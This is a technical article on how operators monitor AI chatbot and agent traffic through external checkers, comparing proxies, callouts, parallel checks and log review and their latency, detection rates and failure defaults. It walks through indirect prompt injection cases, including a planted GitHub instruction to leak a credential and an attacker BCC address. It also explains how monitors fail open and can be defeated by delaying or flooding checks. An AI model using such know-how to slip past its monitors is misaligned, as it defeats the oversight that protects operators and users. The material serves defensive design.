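# Third-party moderation and monitoring of AI traffic outside the request path

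## What it means for a monitor to sit off the request path

An operator is a company that runs an application built on a large language model, such as a chatbot or coding assistant. Operators usually check the traffic between their users and the model for harmful content, attempts to subvert the model, leaks of private data and, where the model can act on other systems, unauthorised actions. Many leave part of this work to an external monitor, a checking service run by another organisation. The monitor returns a verdict, which may be "allow" or "block" or a risk score.

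In the most familiar arrangement, every message passes through the monitor. The operator can instead query the monitor and wait for its answer, send it a copy of the traffic, give it logs afterwards, or share only counts and timings. People call most of these arrangements "off-path" or "out-of-band", but they differ greatly in what the monitor can read and what it can stop.

### The path of one request

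The request path is the chain of systems that a user's request and the model's reply must pass through. *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki's article for the monitoring company Datadog, follows one request through an agent, an application that lets a model act through outside programs. A user asks the agent to read and summarise an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. The application combines the request with earlier context into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model answers with a tool call, a request to run an outside function with stated arguments. Here, the function fetches the issue. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer, which the application passes to the user.

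A checker can attach at four points in this loop: before the prompt goes to the model, before a tool runs, after the tool returns, and before the final answer leaves. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, the GitHub issue contained a planted instruction to fetch a stored credential and put it in the reply, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Datadog had turned blocking off so that the attack could finish. Its checker passed the user's request and the call that fetched the issue, which were both harmless, and flagged the issue text, the call for the credential, the credential and the final answer. The six checks took between 1.46 and 2.16 seconds each, a little over ten seconds in total. One staged run can't establish a detection rate, but it shows that a checker reading only the user's request would have found nothing wrong.

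Ten seconds is a long delay in a conversation. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for agents, uses a single check just before the reply to avoid adding a delay after every call. In the GitHub example, this check would keep the credential from the user, but it would come too late if the planted instruction had told the agent to email the credential to a stranger.

### The inline proxy

A checker is inline when traffic passes through it. Inline checkers are usually proxies, servers that accept the application's request and make their own request to the model. The network company Cloudflare sells one. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how the proxy runs each prompt through a safety classifier and, depending on the customer's settings, flags the prompt or blocks it before the model receives it. The proxy handles the model's responses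 the same way.

A router on the request path can read model traffic, even though that traffic normally travels under TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a second one to the model's provider, so it can read prompts, replies, tool arguments and any credentials in the text while it handles the request. The router can also change them, and the client cannot tell whether the tool call it receives is the one the model produced. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 commodity routers in which Liu and colleagues found nine that injected malicious tool calls and 18 that misused credentials in transit.

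Relaying the traffic adds little delay. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal sends its model traffic. In a benchmark against a stand-in for the model, the gateway's core request path added a median of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, at more than 2,200 requests a second. Datadog's checks took several hundred times as long. The comparison is rough because the two systems do different jobs, but it suggests that most of the delay comes from checking the content. Moving the check off the request path saves little time if the traffic still waits for the result.

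An inline proxy also misses anything that takes another route. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a file that the agent's software writes directly, or a job that it leaves with the operating system's scheduler. They also assess which routes each of eight designs covers. A plain gateway in front of remote tool servers checks one of the 15 unconditionally. Permission checks inside the agent's own software cover five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13, but it receives only file paths and network addresses, not message text or tool names. Most of these counts come from analysis, since the experiments tested only four of the routes. The one kernel product that Toyoda and colleagues ran fell well short of the theoretical coverage, missing eight of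 15 test actions, including all seven tool calls.

### Four separate questions

A monitor is off-path when traffic reaches its destination without passing through the monitor. Off-path monitors can still differ in whether traffic waits for them, what they can read, and who operates them.

The term "out-of-band" does not reliably mean off the request path either. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, uses it for policy checks outside the agent's own reasoning, and his prototype is an HTTP proxy. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses it for controls in a gateway that every model call passes through. Both designs are inline. They have a real advantage, since the agent cannot argue with the control or edit its records, but the traffic still passes through the monitor.

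A service can hold up traffic without carrying it. PayPal's proxy uses two separate services, neither of which forwards anything to the model. The proxy sends each request to a control service and holds it until that service has checked identity, access rights and budget. If the control service is down, the proxy rejects the request, which is called failing closed. The proxy also sends a mirrored copy of requests and responses to a metrics service, but does not wait for it. If the metrics service is down, traffic continues, which is called failing open. A callout is a side request that holds up the main request until a verdict comes back, like the one to the control service. Grafana's *Set up guards* describes a callout to an outside firm, in which code in the customer's application requests permission from Grafana's monitoring service before each call to the model.

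A parallel check is an intermediate case. LiteLLM, a gateway for model traffic, can send a request to the model and to a checker from the security firm HiddenLayer at the same time. According to LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails*, the model starts immediately, but the gateway holds the response until the check returns.

A monitor can read only what the operator sends it. TrueFoundry, which sells another gateway, sends the whole conversation to a checker by default, but customers can limit this to the most recent messages. It also removes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, for all but one of the checkers it supports. The router that Xie and colleagues built shares less. It keeps readable text inside protected hardware, and the machine around it receives only usage data such as token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word), completion status and response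 time.

| Arrangement | Does traffic pass through the monitor? | Does traffic wait for it? | What can it read? | Who operates it? (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline proxy | Yes | Yes | Everything it carries | PayPal for itself; Cloudflare for customers |
| Callout | No | Yes, until a verdict or a time limit | The fields the operator sends | PayPal for itself; Grafana for customers |
| Parallel check | No | Generation does not; release usually does | Usually the input, whole or in part | HiddenLayer for LiteLLM users |
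| Mirrored copy | No | No | Whatever the operator duplicates | PayPal for itself |
| Log review | No | No; the check follows the event | Whatever the operator stored, perhaps after redaction | Grafana for customers |
| Metadata feed | No | Usually not | Account, time, length, tool name and similar data, without the text | The router's host, in the design of Xie and colleagues |

The other columns do not determine the last one, since an operator could run any of the six itself or hire an outsider to do it. A monitor also does not always need readable text, because some methods compute a verdict on encrypted data.

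### Where the definition strains

Grafana's service carries no traffic between the application and the model, but it can still cause a request to be blocked. The service returns a verdict, and code inside the application, the enforcement point, does the blocking. The service can also return a cleaned-up copy of the messages for the application to send in place of the originals. This gives it nearly as much control over the input as an inline proxy has, but the operator can remove that control by changing its own code. Because enforcement depends on the application, requests can go unchecked. By default, the application waits up to five seconds and then proceeds if the request to the service fails. An application that never makes the callout is not checked at all. SCC DigitalHub's *AI Service Guardrails*, the documentation of an AI platform, notes this weakness in checks that each application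 must apply for itself. Microsoft offers a similar callout for agents' tool calls, through a webhook.

The parallel check strains the definition in another way, because part of the work waits and part does not. Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, the documentation of a software library, gives the total time for three settings. With *g* for the check and *m* for the model:

- check first, then model: *g* + *m*
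- both together: max(*g*, *m*)
- check after the response: *m*

If the check takes 2 seconds and the model takes 3, the user waits 5 seconds when the check runs before the model, 3 when the two run in parallel, and 3 when the check is off the request path, so the parallel check adds no delay. If the check takes 5 seconds, the waits are 8, 5 and 3 seconds. Running the check in parallel also limits what it can do. Fiddler, another maker of checkers, notes that its parallel mode can accept or reject an input but cannot redact it, because the model already has the text.

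Holding the reply until checks finish is enough for a chatbot that only writes, but it may not be enough for an agent, which can act before a parallel check finishes. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents a toolkit for building agents, input checks run in parallel by default, and the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check fails. A blocking setting prevents both. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that setting where starting the agent is too costly or risky, and advises developers who need checks around every custom tool call to put them next to the tool that causes the side effect. TrueFoundry runs input validation alongside the model and cancels the model's work if validation fails, but it holds each tool call until its checks have passed.

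A streamed reply has no single moment of release, because the application shows it piece by piece as the model generates it. A checker that needs the full text cannot judge the reply until the user has read most of it. TrueFoundry skips output checks on streamed replies for this reason. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes a setting that checks the reply after the stream ends, for audit only, without delaying the first token. The checker in *FreoStream* (2026) judges each token as it is generated. When it flags a problem, a second model reasons in parallel about where the text is heading, and generation stops only if the second model also flags a problem. Other asynchronous filters release text first and act on it later. The exposure window is the time or amount of output between release and the moment a late verdict takes effect.

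The last case is a third party's model running on the operator's own machines. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful prompts and replies, for anyone to download, and SCC DigitalHub recommends it to operators who prefer to host a classifier themselves, especially where privacy matters. An operator who does so has no external monitor, because Meta chose the training data and the default categories of harm but receives no traffic and gives no verdicts. When Cloudflare runs the same classifier on its machines, the classifier is an external monitor and Cloudflare reads the text. Product names often don't show who runs the classifier. LiteLLM's *PromptGuard* describes a third-party checker that customers can host themselves, and LiteLLM's settings for HiddenLayer require a client ID and secret only when the customer uses the hosted service.

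### Measuring how well a checker detects

A checker makes a false positive when it flags a harmless item and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% for a checker in production use. Suppose the first rate is a share of harmless requests and the second a share of harmful ones. At those upper limits, if 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the checker catches 98 of them, misses 2, and flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests.

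Recall is the share of harmful items that the checker flags, here 98 of 100, or 98%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 98 of 197, or about 50%. Precision is this low despite a false-positive rate of 1% because harmless requests are so much more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same checker would reach a precision of about 92%. F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.66 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. An F1 score from a test set in which half the items are attacks may therefore poorly predict performance on ordinary traffic.

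All these figures assume a fixed threshold. Most checkers produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Datadog's product, for example, has a sensitivity setting that trades missed attacks against false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. If two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A checker with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold the operator needs.

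The false alarm rate also depends on where the monitor is attached. In tests on robots and similar agents, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks when checking at the perception stage and 18.39% at the planning stage. On 9,900 harmless requests, those rates would mean about 265 and 1,820 false alarms, respectively.

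## Holding an action while an external monitor decides

A callout is most useful just before a tool call, when the operator can still cancel the action. Microsoft offers this feature, called "external threat detection", in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Each time the agent plans to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends a monitor a description of the planned call, waits for the reply, and then runs the tool or skips it. The customer chooses the monitor, which can be Microsoft's security product Defender, a rival product, or a service the customer built.

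### The Copilot Studio webhook

The connection is a webhook, a web address that one system calls automatically when a certain event occurs. Microsoft's developer documentation asks the monitor to support two kinds of request. One only confirms, during set-up, that the monitor is reachable. The other describes the planned tool call in four parts:

- the planning context: the user's message and, optionally, the agent's reason for choosing the tool, recent chat messages and the outputs of earlier tools
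- the tool's definition: its name, its description and the parameters it accepts and returns
- the input values that the agent wants to pass to the tool
- metadata that identifies the agent and the conversation and, optionally, the user, the event that started the agent and the step in its plan

In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer, John Doe, whose address an earlier tool has looked up. The agent plans to call "Send email" with that address, customer@foobar.com, in the "to" field and hacker@evil.com in the BCC field, which would send the attacker a copy without John Doe seeing it. In the sample reply, the monitor sets "blockAction" to true and adds a reason code, a sentence about the noncompliant BCC address, and a diagnostic with the field and its value. To allow the call, the monitor would only need to set "blockAction" to false.

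A monitor could reach this verdict from the input values alone, using a list of permitted email domains. It could also compare the input values with the conversation, where nobody mentioned a second recipient and no tool returned the attacker's address. That comparison would catch an unrequested copy even if the attacker had an address on a permitted domain. The reply does not repeat the tool's name or the input values, so the monitor relies on Copilot Studio to run the same call it described.

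If the monitor blocks the call, the agent stops and tells the user that their message was blocked. The check covers only agents that use "generative orchestration", in which a model chooses the tools as it goes. Classic agents, which follow flows written in advance, never contact the monitor.

Microsoft (2026) describes how Defender would use the webhook against three attacks. In one, an email to an invoice mailbox hides an instruction to search the agent's internal documents and send the results to the attacker. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never reads the documents. In another, an employee plants instructions in a shared document, and the agent opens a confidential file and tries to email its contents to an outside address. Defender blocks the email, but the agent has already read the file. These are illustrations, and Microsoft gives no detection rate for them. According to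 Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender also raises an alert when it blocks a call. Blocking works without any connection to Microsoft 365, but the alert appears in the security portal only if the customer has connected a separate Microsoft 365 component.

Customers cannot choose which fields to share, so a monitor receives the chat history even if it does not need it. When Microsoft launched the feature in 2025, it advised organisations to turn it on only if they were comfortable sharing all the data.

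### What CrowdStrike checks

CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* explains that the security company's service analyses only the tool's name and input values, which are a small part of what it receives. The service does not analyse the prompt, because the model has already received it by the time Copilot Studio makes the callout. It does log the latest user message and the conversation history, although customers can limit logging to metadata.

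This is enough to check a BCC address against a list, but not to tell whether the user asked for the email. CrowdStrike also cannot scan a tool's output when the tool returns it, because Copilot Studio makes the callout only before the tool runs. The output may reach CrowdStrike with the agent's next planned call, but CrowdStrike does not analyse it there. In the GitHub attack that Matsuzaki staged, a check like this could have flagged the call that fetched the credential. It would have missed the planted instruction in the issue text, and also the final answer that contained the credential, since a reply to the user is not a tool call.

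The webhook also limits a monitor to allowing or blocking the whole call, so the monitor cannot remove the BCC address and let the email go to John Doe. If a customer selects a CrowdStrike rule that would normally redact text, the service reports the match and allows the call. A company that reuses a redaction policy from another CrowdStrike integration could therefore lose its protection without seeing an error.

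### One second to answer

The monitor must answer in less than one second. If it doesn't, the agent defaults to "allow" and runs the tool, according to the developer documentation.

Microsoft's page for administrators describes a setting for when the monitor returns an error or does not respond in time. By default the agent carries on, but an administrator can choose "Block the query" instead. According to a note further down the same page, however, the tool runs after one second regardless of this choice. According to CrowdStrike's documentation, Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the customer selected. This is more plausible, because the setting explicitly covers slow responses, but an operator who relies on blocking should test it with a monitor that deliberately responds late. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* provides a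 test prompt that always produces a block verdict, which confirms that blocking works when the monitor answers but does not test the time limit.

The feature's release status is also unclear. The administrator page carries a preview notice and a warning against production use, but the reseller Itelio reproduces an earlier announcement from Microsoft that gives 10 December 2025 as the date of general availability. *Copilot Studio* (Sanfilippo, 2026), a roadmap from June, labels monitoring by Defender as a preview, but not monitoring by third parties. The preview notice on the administrator page may be out of date, or it may now apply only to Defender.

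### The price of failing open or closed

Suppose 3% of verdicts arrive late, for safe and unsafe calls alike, and the monitor catches 90% of unsafe calls when its verdict is on time. Failing open then blocks 0.97 × 0.90 = 87.3% of unsafe calls. Failing closed also blocks the 3% of unsafe calls whose verdicts are late, for a total of 90.3%, but it blocks 3% of legitimate calls too, on top of the monitor's false positives.

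The table applies these rates to 10,000 calls, of which 100 are unsafe, and assumes a false-positive rate of 1% for verdicts that arrive in time. The only assumption that changes in the last two rows is that 30% of the verdicts on unsafe calls are late.

| Late verdicts on unsafe calls | Error behaviour | Unsafe calls stopped, of 100 | Legitimate calls stopped, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Fail open | 87 | 96 |
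| 3% | Fail closed | 90 | 393 |
| 30% | Fail open | 63 | 96 |
| 30% | Fail closed | 93 | 393 |

If the monitor's decision is late for 3% of both legitimate and unsafe calls, failing closed stops three more unsafe calls and 297 more legitimate ones than failing open. That is 99 interruptions for each unsafe call stopped, the same as the ratio of legitimate to unsafe calls in the traffic. Failing closed is worth it if one unsafe call does more harm than 99 interruptions, which is likely for a bank transfer and unlikely for a search of public web pages.

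Failing closed becomes more worthwhile when checks on unsafe calls are late more often. If 30% of them are late, failing closed stops 30 more unsafe calls than failing open for the same 297 interruptions, or about ten interruptions per unsafe call stopped. An attacker who could make every check late would defeat a monitor that fails open, however accurate it was.

There are good reasons to expect some correlation between slow decisions and dangerous requests. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's report on its own checker, gives a median delay of 53 milliseconds. About 10% of requests go through a second analysis, which raises the 95th percentile to 571 milliseconds. The vendor doesn't report whether those requests are more dangerous, but the second analysis is presumably for cases the first could not settle. Nearly all of them would still finish within a one-second limit, but with a 100-millisecond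 limit, the requests that most needed the second analysis would be the ones that finished late. An attacker can also delay a decision by lengthening the input or flooding the monitor with other requests.

The correlation can be reversed. *Governed MCP* (2026), a prototype that checks tool calls inside an operating system, applies rules that take little compute before it consults a model. It almost immediately denies any call that breaks one of these rules, so the most obvious attacks get the fastest verdicts.

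Designers differ on whether to block or allow an action when the monitor gives no usable verdict, because they weigh missed threats and false alarms differently. *PolicyGuard* (2026) screens what developers send to coding assistants for confidential data. It blocks the prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns something unreadable or cannot be reached, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses fixed rules to compare a proposed tool call with company policy and the state of a database. If a rule crashes, the call goes ahead, so that a bug does not cause new false blocks. Such a crash is probably a weaker sign of danger than a slow verdict from a model.

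*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) bases the response to a missed monitor deadline on the risk of the action. The system blocks high-risk actions and opens an audit case. Lower-risk actions may proceed, but the system must log and escalate them. Repeated timeouts trip a circuit breaker, which moves the whole deployment into a restricted mode so that the monitor's failure does not spread to everything that depends on it. Copilot Studio has one error setting for each environment, a container that groups agents. An operator could approximate the same policy by placing the agents with dangerous tools in a separate environment.

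### Where the time goes

The delay from a callout is the time spent preparing the request, sending it and the reply over the network, waiting in the monitor's queue, and scoring.

Preparation is usually the smallest part of the delay. The operator's system gathers the conversation and tool outputs and puts them into the monitor's input format. PayPal's gateway typically does comparable work in a few milliseconds.

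Network time depends on distance. In *Held While Waiting* (2026), a study of how long agents sit idle, a round trip between the test client and the model took about 200 milliseconds. For a monitor that far away, network time alone would use a fifth of Copilot Studio's limit. Opening a new encrypted connection typically takes two more round trips, which would bring the total to 600 milliseconds. A monitor on another continent therefore needs connections that stay open between calls.

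Scoring time varies most, and much of the variation comes from how much text the checker writes. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), classifiers and commercial checking services answered in under 0.1 seconds, while general-purpose models that reasoned before deciding took up to 8.6 seconds. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two checkers on the same type of processor. Llama Guard 3 wrote an average of three tokens and took 0.15 seconds per step, while SAFETY SENTRY wrote 78 tokens, including a reason for the verdict and sometimes a question for the user, and took 1.57 seconds. If the system let an action proceed after one second without a verdict, a SAFETY SENTRY verdict that took the average time would arrive after the tool had started.

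A checker can explain its verdict without delaying the action. *Protect* (2025) releases its verdict as soon as the model produces it, after a median of 65 milliseconds for text and 107 for images, and then generates the explanation for the logs. The checker in *Persona Guardrail* writes almost nothing, so it spends most of its time reading the input. It reduces that time by caching its computation for the part of the prompt that stays the same. Its median latency was 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, and the 90th percentile stayed near 60. These figures exclude network and application time and apply to inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, which a callout with a long chat history and several tool outputs could easily exceed.

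Queueing can push a fast monitor past its deadline. In *Governed MCP*, one check takes about 0.36 seconds and the prototype runs only one at a time, so it can handle at most 2.8 calls a second. If ten agents submit calls at the same moment, two get their verdicts within a second and the third waits 1.08 seconds. The problem starts well below full capacity. When calls arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and each check takes *s* seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

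λ*s*² / (2(1 − λ*s*))

At one call a second, the wait is 0.10 seconds, and the verdict arrives after 0.46 seconds on average. At two calls a second, the verdict takes 0.82 seconds, and at 2.5 it takes almost two seconds. A modest rise in traffic can therefore cause a monitor that usually meets its deadline to miss it most of the time. A commercial monitor would run many checks in parallel, but its delays would rise just as steeply as it approached capacity.

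### Paying at every step

An agent has to pass a check before every tool call, while a chatbot that answers one question may need only one. The delays add up because the agent usually cannot plan its next step until it has the result of the current one. In *Held While Waiting*, the median model call took 4.23 seconds and the median call to a stand-in tool took 0.97 seconds. Waiting one second for a verdict would double the time for the tool call and lengthen the whole cycle by about a fifth. The study found shorter waits in deployed agents, where a one-second check would add proportionally more delay.

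In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the total delay on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. Their checker took 0.6 seconds per call and ran 4.22 times per task, which added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the task's running time. The delay was much larger in *AgentBouncer* (2026), which checks the requests that a coding agent's tools make to the operating system. An average of 7.8 model decisions raised the time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. A rival system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and added 356% to the running time. The total delay can depend more on how finely a monitor divides the agent's work than on the speed of each check.

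One way to reduce the delay is to send fewer calls to the slow checker. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first compares each action with fixed rules and a small classifier, which together take less than 10 milliseconds per task. Only the 3.1% of actions that these checks leave undecided go to a model that takes 1.2 seconds. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model judges every action. The fast checks have to be good at identifying the actions they cannot judge. Switching off the model in *Governed MCP* but keeping the rules reduced the share of dangerous calls caught from 81% to 27%, on a test set of 101 calls that the paper's author had labelled himself.

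Failing closed also interrupts a larger share of tasks when each task makes several calls. If 3% of verdicts are late and the delays are independent, a task with ten tool calls has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26% chance of at least one late verdict. An operator who accepts a 3% interruption rate per call may not expect a quarter of ten-call tasks to be interrupted. Some of those tasks will stop partway. Microsoft's invoice agent, for example, could update a customer's record and then fail to send the confirmation.

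### Defaults in other products

LiteLLM connects its gateway to several dozen external checkers, including Microsoft Defender, which checks tool calls before they run. These integrations have different defaults for when a checker fails. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, an interface that any monitoring company can implement, fails closed, meaning it blocks the request. So does the Palo Alto Networks integration described in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*. The Gray Swan integration described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open, letting the request continue. TrueFoundry's gateway also lets requests continue by default when a checker times out or returns a server error.

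| Callout | Time limit | Default without a usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | 1 second | Tool runs |
| Grafana | 5 seconds | Request proceeds |
| LiteLLM, generic interface | Operator's choice | Request fails |
| LiteLLM with Palo Alto Networks | 10 seconds | Request fails |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | 30 seconds | Request proceeds |
| *PolicyGuard* | 10 seconds | Prompt stays blocked |

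A long time limit reduces the number of missing verdicts, but users wait longer when the monitor is down. Retries multiply this wait if each attempt gets the full time limit, as in LiteLLM's generic interface. There, a 5-second limit can hold a request for 10 seconds with one retry and 30 seconds with the maximum of five.

Products also differ in which errors "fail open" covers. Palo Alto Networks lets an operator allow requests through after timeouts, network failures and rate-limit errors, but a rejected access key or an invalid security profile always blocks them. An expired key therefore stops traffic, and somebody notices. NeuralTrust's fail-open setting also covers rejected keys, so traffic would continue unchecked until somebody read the warnings. When set to fail open, both products let requests through after a rate-limit error, so a burst of traffic large enough to exhaust the quota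 also switches off the check.

A monitor can reply on time without giving a usable verdict. LiteLLM accepts a verdict from Gray Swan only if it contains a score between 0 and 1 and no error flag, and treats anything else as a failed check. Fiddler has separate settings for two kinds of failure. Its sample configuration blocks requests if the gateway cannot reach the service. If the service responds but one of its internal detectors has timed out, the request goes through by default, and the operator has to change a second setting to block it.

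An operator whose gateway fails open needs a record of what went through unchecked. LiteLLM's generic interface writes a critical-level log entry for every bypass, with an identifier for the call. With Palo Alto Networks as the monitor, the gateway marks the response "unscanned", so the operator can find those responses and check them later.

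## Checking a copy after the output has been released

An operator can avoid the delay of a callout by releasing the output at once and having the monitor check a copy. The copy may be the text of a reply that is still streaming, a duplicate of each message, or a batch of stored logs. Because nothing waits for the verdict, the monitor can use a slower and more careful model. But the verdict arrives after the user has seen the text or the agent has acted, so its value depends on how late it is and what the operator can still stop or reverse.

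### Filtering a stream

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, can filter a streamed reply in two ways. By default, it buffers part of the reply, runs its filter on that part, and then either releases the text or blocks it and returns an error, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In asynchronous mode, it sends the user each token as the model generates it and runs the filter at the same time, so the filter detects a violation only after the user has the text. Microsoft warned customers of this trade-off between speed and safety when it announced the mode.

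A developer in the forum thread, whose streamed replies had been stalling after the first chunk, found that they arrived very quickly after switching to asynchronous filtering. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default filter for applications that cannot remove text after showing it and for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter where low latency is critical.

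Amazon Bedrock, the equivalent service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, offers the same choice through a single setting, described in AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*. In the default, synchronous mode, Bedrock buffers one or more chunks of the reply and scans them before sending them to the user. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, this adds some latency but improves accuracy. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends chunks without waiting for the scan, so detecting a violation can affect only later chunks.

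These are the cloud providers' own filters, running on traffic the providers already carry. An external monitor that checked a stream without holding it would have the same delay, plus the time needed to receive the copy and return a result.

### The exposure window

The exposure window, from release until a late verdict takes effect, has three parts:

exposure window = wait for the next check + time to reach a verdict + time to act on it

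Suppose an asynchronous filter checks text in increments of 1,000 characters, a token averages four characters, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Each increment is then 250 tokens long and takes five seconds to generate. If the verdict takes 0.5 seconds and ending the stream takes another 0.2, a harmful sentence is on the screen for up to 5.7 seconds if it comes at the start of an increment, and for 0.7 seconds if it comes at the end. In both cases the model writes another 35 tokens after the increment ends and before the stream stops.

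At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 23 words in 5.7 seconds, while the increment holds perhaps 190. If the application deletes the text when it ends the stream, a human reader may miss most of it, but a program that consumes the stream will already have all of it.

For an agent, the number of actions is a better measure than the number of characters. In *Held While Waiting*, the median model call and tool call together took 5.2 seconds. At that pace, an agent makes about one more tool call in a five-second window and about 350 in half an hour.

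Smaller increments shorten the wait for the next check, but they also mean more checks, each of which could interrupt a harmless reply. If every check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and a reply went through 50 independent checks, the filter would cut off about 40% of harmless replies. The real share would be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text. Still, the operator needs a threshold that limits false alarms over the whole reply.

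### Choosing when to stop

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple way to set this threshold. At each step, a separate verifier model reads the reply so far and estimates the probability that it is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the estimate falls below the threshold λ.

To choose λ, the operator runs the verifier over past replies that already have a label of safe or unsafe. Suppose there are *n* safe replies, and *k* of them would have triggered an alarm at some point. For a target false-alarm rate ε, the operator picks the highest λ that satisfies

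(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 safe replies and a target of 1%, *k* can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 safe replies, no threshold meets a 1% target, because the left side exceeds 1% even when *k* is zero. The formula counts each reply once, no matter how many times it was checked, so the limit applies to the whole reply.

This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over the sets of past replies that the operator might have collected, but an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that causes too many false alarms. A stricter version uses a lower threshold, which keeps the rate within the target for all but a small, chosen share of possible sets. With the lower threshold, the monitor misses more unsafe replies.

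An operator who worries more about missed harm than false alarms can use labelled unsafe replies to limit the share of such replies that the monitor misses. This sets no limit on the false-alarm rate, which was high in the experiments when the permitted share of misses was low. Both kinds of guarantee assume that new traffic resembles the labelled replies, an assumption that fails when an attacker uses a new technique.

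In experiments with this method, false alarms stayed within the target, but the share of unsafe replies caught varied with the verifier. With Llama Guard as the verifier, the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe replies in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers. With a verifier trained to judge unfinished text, it caught nearly all of another set of harmful replies. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the generating model's own confidence in each token, which takes almost no extra computation. On maths problems, with a target false-alarm rate of about 30%, this signal caught roughly half of the wrong solutions, while a dedicated verifier caught more than 90%.

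In the maths experiments, the simple threshold raised the alarm, on average, about halfway through the wrong solutions it caught. Even if the verifier had answered instantly, about half of such a solution would typically have reached the user, because the score did not fall far enough until then. More elaborate statistical monitors caught more of the errors in some settings, but raised the alarm later.

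### Mirrored copies and stored logs

A mirrored copy waits in a queue until the monitor can check it. The monitor returns its verdict separately, so each copy needs an identifier that the operator can use to find the conversation, account or job to stop. The method also depends on the copy being complete, which it may not be.

An overloaded monitor is harder to notice with a mirrored copy than with a callout. A callout that takes too long causes timeouts, which appear in error logs or annoy users. A mirrored copy waits longer in the queue while the application works normally. If 100 messages arrive each second and the monitor can check 90, the backlog after an hour is 36,000 messages, and a new message waits 6 minutes and 40 seconds for its check. An operator who relies on a mirrored copy therefore needs to track the age of the oldest unchecked message.

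In scheduled log review, most of the exposure window is the wait for the next review. If a job runs every night and events occur evenly through the day, an event waits 12 hours on average and up to 24, plus the time the job takes. The delay lets the reviewer read a whole conversation, including its outcome, and compare it with others from the same account. The logs have to be kept until the review, which can conflict with a promise to delete them.

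A gateway can also log a checker's verdict and forward the content unchanged, as in the audit mode described in agentgateway's *Bedrock guardrails*. An operator could use this mode to count false alarms on real traffic before letting the checker block anything.

Many operators cannot afford to review everything with a strong model, so they may sample. In a random 5% sample, a single harmful exchange has a 5% chance of review. If an attack takes 20 separate exchanges, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sampling therefore works better against a long campaign than against a single leak, though the reviewer still has to recognise the sampled exchange as part of an attack.

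### What a late verdict can undo

The operator's options after a late verdict differ mainly in how much of the harm they reverse.

| Response | What it can stop or reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| End the stream | The rest of the reply | The text already delivered |
| Retract the text | Further reading inside the application | What the user has read or copied, and what a program has passed on |
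| Suspend the account or agent | Later requests and actions | Completed actions, and programs the agent left running elsewhere |
| Reverse a transaction | The loss, if the other party or the bank can still cancel it | Money that has already moved on |
| Alert a person | Nothing until the person acts | All the harm done in the meantime |

Disclosure is the hardest harm to reverse, because nobody can make a recipient forget what they have read. The operator can sometimes make the leaked information useless, which is possible for a credential but not for a medical history. In Datadog's GitHub demonstration, the agent's final answer contained a stored credential. A late verdict could not have kept it out of the answer, but the operator could have revoked it before anyone used it.

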